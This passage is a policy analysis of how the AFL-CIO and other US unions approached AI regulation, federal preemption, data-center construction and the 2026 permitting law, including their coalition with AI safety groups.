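This argument is strong for rules about what a chatbot may tell a child but weaker for SB 947, because a warehouse can add a human reviewer without anyone retraining a model. A state law that required developers to test hiring software for bias before selling it would be much more exposed to preemption, as would some laws that matter to unions in the creative industries. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Writers and actors could use those summaries to find out whether a company had trained on their work.

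The sponsors retreated in stages. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, applies only to companies that train very large models, using more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which have little to do with workplace rules. On November 19, Trahan published a summary that weakens this further to "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. As of November 29, the sponsors had not released the full text. If it matches the summary, it would meet the unions' main objection to the June draft. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

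### What labor wants from Congress

Labor supports a federal AI law that sets a national minimum and lets states exceed it. On April 28, 2026, 40 organizations sent Congress a letter asking for this. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute led the effort with the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to unions, and two other groups. The AFL-CIO signed separately, as did affiliates including the AFT, CWA and the food workers' union. The text is in EPI's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

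The signers argued for a federal minimum because workers in states that do nothing need protection, and because AI changes so quickly that a fixed national rule would soon be out of date. They praised existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor market data but made few detailed demands of their own.

Shuler was blunter that day at the National Press Club, calling unregulated AI the "single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). The federation had sounded much more hopeful when it launched the institute in 2021.

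More specific demands came in a policy playbook that EPI began publishing in October 2026, with the Technology Institute as a partner in the series. EPI staff wrote the first two briefs. The first, Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, is about unemployment insurance and makes five recommendations:

- Pay higher benefits for longer.
- Let more workers qualify, under more uniform rules.
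- Change employers' incentives so that they don't work against access to benefits.
- Design the delivery of benefits around workers' needs.
- Build better data systems to support people while they look for work.

The third probably refers to how unemployment insurance is funded. An employer's tax usually rises when its former workers claim benefits, so employers have a reason to contest those claims.

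EPI is wary of a separate program for people who lose their jobs to AI, because it would be difficult to decide who qualifies and Congress might let the program expire. Suppose the warehouse buys robots and lays off 40 pickers in the same month that it loses its largest customer. It would be hard to tell which workers AI displaced, and they all need the money equally. California's SB 951 has the same problem, because an employer could blame the lost customer and leave AI out of its layoff notice. General unemployment insurance avoids this problem and would be useful even if AI destroyed few jobs.

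The Economic Policy Institute published the second brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, on November 30. In it, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs but need unions to win protections. They call on Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills like the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act.

The PRO Act is a general union-rights bill that dates from 2019. It would punish employers who break labor law and provide for arbitration when talks on a first contract stall. Arbitration could matter for AI rules, since the ZeniMax testers waited more than two years after union recognition for the contract that contained their AI rules. The bill would also override state laws that let workers avoid paying for union representation. Unions are therefore willing to accept preemption when it strengthens their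 position, and they object to the AI proposals mostly because of what Congress would put in place of state law.

### Labor and the AI safety groups

The signers of the April letter included Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, which both campaign for AI safety laws. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), signed after the letter had gone to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already hosted a letter in December 2025 in which the AFT and the transport workers' union opposed preemption in the defense bill (ARI, 2025).

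Labor and these groups both want companies to test AI and answer for harm, and both want states to be free to act. But safety groups worry mostly that developers will build systems that nobody can control or that help someone make a biological weapon, while unions worry mostly about what employers do with systems that work as intended. The warehouse software could pass every test for catastrophic risk and still penalize the picker for a jammed conveyor, and even an excellent union contract at the warehouse would do nothing about a dangerous model in a developer's data center.

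The June draft brought out the difference because it offered something to people worried about catastrophic risk. Its first title sets rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, appreciated the attempt but wanted states to keep the lead, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that another safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Steinhauser's group later signed the joint letter against the draft alongside the AFT, CWA and the service employees. The coalition of unions and safety groups could come under more strain if Congress offered strict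 rules for frontier models in exchange for overriding state workplace laws, since a safety group might accept that trade but unions would have little reason to.

The AFL-CIO's eight principles include no special rules for frontier models and don't mention superintelligence, though their demands for testing and liability would also apply to frontier developers. The April letter contains no demands on either subject. Some affiliates have gone further on frontier rules by signing the joint letter against the June draft, which describes federal audits of frontier developers as a legitimate proposal that Congress should consider without preemption.

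Individual labor leaders have also talked about larger dangers. When the federation launched its principles, Gonzalez called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes Weingarten saying that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction". The federation itself often uses the term "AI safety", but usually to mean protections at work and against misuse of data. Shuler's call for "AI Safety Guardrails" in Sacramento, for example, was about workers' jobs, rights and freedoms.

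## Data centers and disagreement among unions in 2026

AFL-CIO unions mostly agree that employers need rules for using AI, but they agree much less about data centers. Some of their members build data centers for a living, while others fear the centers will run the software that replaces them. In June 2026, delegates to the federation's convention in Minneapolis adopted Resolution 7, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, which addresses both subjects.

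### What the AFL-CIO resolved

The resolution came from the federation's executive council and passed easily, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. In it the AFL-CIO restates its eight AI principles and promises a national campaign with three objectives:

- Guardrails: Every state should pass laws against harms such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and unsafe work. In government, AI should not decide people's rights or serve as an excuse to eliminate jobs.
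- Guarantees during economic transitions: Unions should use bargaining, legislation and collective action to prevent job losses. Government, employers and "Big Tech" should share responsibility for a stronger safety net.
- Growth and opportunity: Employers should bargain over both the development and the introduction of AI. Workers should share in the economic gains and get good training.

The guarantees are the most ambitious and the vaguest of these. The AFL-CIO doesn't say how much technology companies should contribute or through what tax. It wants to avoid a repeat of what happened to workers who lost jobs to trade. Congress has not renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for those workers, and the federation counts nearly 200,000 people who have gone without the program's help.

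The AFL-CIO's tone toward technology companies is much harsher than in 2023, when it and Microsoft promised each other dialogue and cooperation. It now accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of promoting "false, utopian visions" and of spending a fortune in politics to block rules. It tells elected leaders they must choose between Big Tech's drive for profit and working people. Still, it offers to work with businesses "willing to choose a different path forward", which could include Microsoft.

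The AFL-CIO is calmer about data centers. It wants union members to build, operate, secure and maintain them, and it wants data centers to pay their fair share of energy and water costs. If a utility builds a power line for a new data center and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay for part of it. The AFL-CIO leaves each state to decide what taxes are fair, but it wants any tax breaks to come with labor standards and states to take the money back from companies that don't meet them. It also wants developers to disclose as much as the law allows and to deal with unions and local communities.

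The AFL-CIO does not call for a moratorium on new data centers. The data center section of its resolution describes them as the foundation of the internet and the digital economy, and doesn't mention AI. A developer could meet every condition in that section and then rent the building to a company whose software replaces union members. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, told Bloomberg Law that the resolution fell short and that she wanted all the unions "in one room" to compare how AI affects their sectors (*Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, 2026).

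### Construction jobs against other jobs

Data centers accounted for only 2.3 percent of US construction spending, according to Census Bureau figures that Bloomberg Law reported in June. But data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was down nearly 8 percent from a year earlier.

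Data center work matters a great deal to people who are out of work whenever a project ends. In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has gained many more hours of work and taken on hundreds of apprentices.

The jobs that AI may eliminate are harder to count. Mills Rodrigo cites a warning by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that AI could push unemployment up to 20 percent, and reports that employers have already cited AI in laying off tens of thousands of workers. Amodei's warning is a forecast, and the layoffs may include cuts that employers would have made anyway, since citing AI makes a company look better than citing falling sales.

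If the forecasts are even roughly right, far more jobs would be lost than gained in construction. But the leader of an electricians' local can count this year's apprentices, while nobody can tell an office worker whether stopping a particular data center would save their job. I expect construction unions to lobby harder for that reason alone, even if they take the forecasts seriously.

### What the building trades give and get

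Only about 11 percent of construction workers belonged to a union in 2025, so the building trades need developers to choose union labor if they are to benefit from a construction boom. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a coalition of 14 construction unions that is also a department of the AFL-CIO, has negotiated with technology companies for the use of union labor.

In March 2026 NABTU announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for building the Stargate campus in Michigan, an Oracle and OpenAI data center project. It has also partnered with Microsoft to build facilities and train workers.

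Companies building data centers get skilled workers and political help from construction unions, which can bring members to a city council meeting or lobby local lawmakers when neighbors oppose a project. "It's helpful to have us in the room," NABTU's chief of staff, Mike Monroe, told Bloomberg Law. In May the IBEW urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction and for strong labor standards instead.

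These agreements give the building trades something more definite than the AFL-CIO got from Microsoft in 2023, because a developer needs electricians and local approval before it can open a data center. They do little for workers elsewhere, such as office workers, whose problem starts after the data center opens, when the electricians have less leverage.

### The argument over a moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a moratorium on new data centers. Sanders wants it to last until Congress passes safeguards for AI in the workplace. About half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions stood with Sanders at an event in April, but only the nurses' and flight attendants' leaders explicitly backed a slowdown. National Nurses United has endorsed the legislation. The flight attendants' union has not, although its leader, Sara Nelson, says "we got to slow down"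 and regulate.

Jamie Brown, president of the nurses' union, said at the event that executives were using untested AI in hospitals to push unsafe staffing levels, override nurses' judgment and monitor them. Brown also called the growth of data centers a public health and environmental crisis. Nurses who already see harm from AI at work have good reason to want rules in place before data centers expand.

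Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, an AFL-CIO affiliate, wants all of labor to oppose data center construction because of the technology it makes possible. Turner was answering Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, who had argued in August that people who want to keep streaming films and using chatbots should support data centers. Slaiman is right that the public uses data centers, but Turner's appeal to solidarity is the hardest argument for the building trades to answer. Unions ask their members to refuse work that undercuts other workers, such as work that requires crossing a picket line, and Turner views building the infrastructure for automation in much the same way.

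The best argument for the moratorium is that it would give labor leverage. Technology companies now have little reason to want a law on workplace AI. If they couldn't build data centers until Congress passed one, they would have a strong reason to help it pass. The proposal could also draw wide public support, since seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Mills Rodrigo cites. But some of those people would probably accept a data center in another state, so they may not want a national halt.

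The building trades answer that using a moratorium as leverage would hurt construction workers. If Congress deadlocked over workplace rules, as it usually does, the halt would continue and electricians would stay out of work because of a dispute they can't settle. Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO also opposes a moratorium. She told Axios that hospitals and universities need the computing power, and she thinks "we can build data centers responsibly."

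A moratorium would also do little about some of the harms unions describe. Software used to discipline warehouse workers needs little computing power and could run in the country's more than 4,000 existing data centers. A moratorium would do more to slow the development of the largest AI models, and so perhaps the replacement of office workers, but companies could also build data centers abroad.

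The AFT, the teachers' union, takes a middle position. Its president, Weingarten, appeared with Sanders but said the union was calling for "protections and safeguards", not a moratorium. The American Association of University Professors, which is affiliated with the AFT, endorsed a moratorium. Weingarten's position fits a union that works with AI companies and whose members both use AI and worry about it. She also gave another reason: "we are deferring to the AFL-CIO within our big labor family." That deference helps keep the federation together, but it also means the AFL-CIO faces less pressure from one of its largest affiliates.

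Shuler said in April that the debate presented "a false choice" and that policies could benefit both workers and communities. Her claim is plausible when the dispute is about water or electricity bills, because a developer can pay more, but it doesn't address Turner's objection to what the data center is for.

### The permitting law

Unions faced a more immediate choice over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it on December 3, and in the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) he promised faster permits and more jobs.

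The law mainly limits lawsuits over projects that a federal agency has approved. Suppose an agency approves a gas plant to power a data center but overlooks the effect on a nearby river. Residents used to have up to six years to sue, and a court could cancel the approval and stop the work. Now they have 150 days, and only people who commented during the public review can sue. If they win, the court can only send the review back for correction, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

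This means a construction worker's project is much less likely to stop halfway. But residents who win in court may gain little if the plant is already running by the time the agency corrects its review.

The table shows where unions stood. Most of the supporters belong to the AFL-CIO, but so do some of the opponents.

| Position on the bill | Union | Relation to the AFL-CIO |
|---|---|---|
| For | NABTU | Department of the federation |
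| For | Boilermakers | Affiliate |
| For | Laborers | Affiliate |
| Had not endorsed it by October 7 | IBEW | Affiliate |
| Against | National Nurses United | Affiliate |
| Against | Association of Flight Attendants | Belongs through the Communications Workers of America |
| Against | International Longshore and Warehouse Union | Left the federation in 2013 |
| Against | National Education Association | Traditionally independent |

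Supporters of the permitting bill focused on jobs. The Boilermakers Union (2026) said that unpredictable permitting had left skilled workers waiting for jobs, and that the bill would keep environmental reviews and public input. The Laborers, with about 540,000 members, urged the House to finish the bill before the end of the year, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Laborers' union urges House to pass Senate-approved permitting bill* (2026). The IBEW was slower to endorse the bill. Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026) noted that the union tends to align with utilities.

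The AFL-CIO also supported the bill, according to the Boilermakers Union's *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026), an appeal to members on the day of the House vote. The union, an AFL-CIO affiliate, was campaigning for the bill, but its claim is consistent with Resolution 7, in which the federation demanded permitting reform and faster project delivery. In the same appeal, the union counted all the building trades as supporters, so the IBEW may have come to support the bill by then.

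The opponents' arguments were mostly about communities. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026) includes letters to House members from the longshore workers' and flight attendants' unions. The longshore union objected to shorter reviews, weaker court challenges and data centers on public land. Three Democratic senators had proposed an amendment to bar data centers from national forests and land the Interior Department manages, but the bill went to the House without it.

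In a letter for the flight attendants, Nelson supported "much-needed updates" to permitting and asked the next Congress to write a better bill. Nelson wanted federal minimum standards for jobs and the environment, and open local negotiations in which workers and residents have a say. These demands are fairly close to the AFL-CIO's own terms for data centers. The two sides differed over whether to take a bill that would bring work now or hold out for one with more protections.

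Johnson, who opposed the bill, wrote that several public-employee unions also opposed it and that it threatened tens of thousands of federal employees. Those unions have their own interest in the matter, because federal employees carry out many of the reviews. They can also argue that an agency with fewer reviewers will miss more problems, including ones that hurt people who live next to a project.

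The building trades supported the permitting reform bill, and their support may have helped it pass the House. Forty-six House Democrats voted for it against their leaders' wishes, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. If all of them had voted no, it would have failed by 203 to 222. Union endorsements made the vote somewhat easier for those Democrats to defend, although many may have wanted more power plants or cheaper electricity anyway. The bill covered much more than data centers, so voting for it did not necessarily mean supporting AI.

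### Does disunity hold labor back?

Shuler made AI a political test in the months before the November 2026 midterm elections. She told Axios in June, "You're either with workers or you're with millionaires," and complained of a "dearth of leadership" among elected officials. The federation invited no potential presidential candidates to its convention, to keep it from becoming too political, but union leaders criticized several of them over AI. Lynch called California Governor Newsom's recent executive order on AI "not helpful" because it called for more research instead of action.

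Local ballot initiatives against data centers did well in November, but Mills Rodrigo argues that labor is too divided to make use of this opposition. According to Mills Rodrigo, top leaders hold back from siding with the public because some of their most powerful unions profit from construction.

The AFL-CIO can't easily join residents who want to stop a data center when its own affiliates are asking the local council to approve it. It has resolved this kind of conflict before by siding with the unions whose jobs were at stake. In 2019, according to Heatmap News, it told the sponsors of the Green New Deal, a plan to move the economy off fossil fuels, that their promises were not "achievable or realistic". Todd Vachon, a labor scholar at Rutgers University, thinks AI will be harder to manage than climate change because this time "the actual technology is the threat".

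The argument is weaker for AI as a whole. Unions have been united on rules for employers, and the building trades' interest in construction did not stop the convention from passing Resolution 7. Disunity also can't fully explain why the AFL-CIO has not endorsed a moratorium. The AFT doesn't build data centers, yet it declined to support a moratorium, and so did Lynch, whose state federation also represents workers outside construction. Many labor leaders want to set terms for AI and would probably hesitate to lead a campaign against it even if the electricians had no stake.
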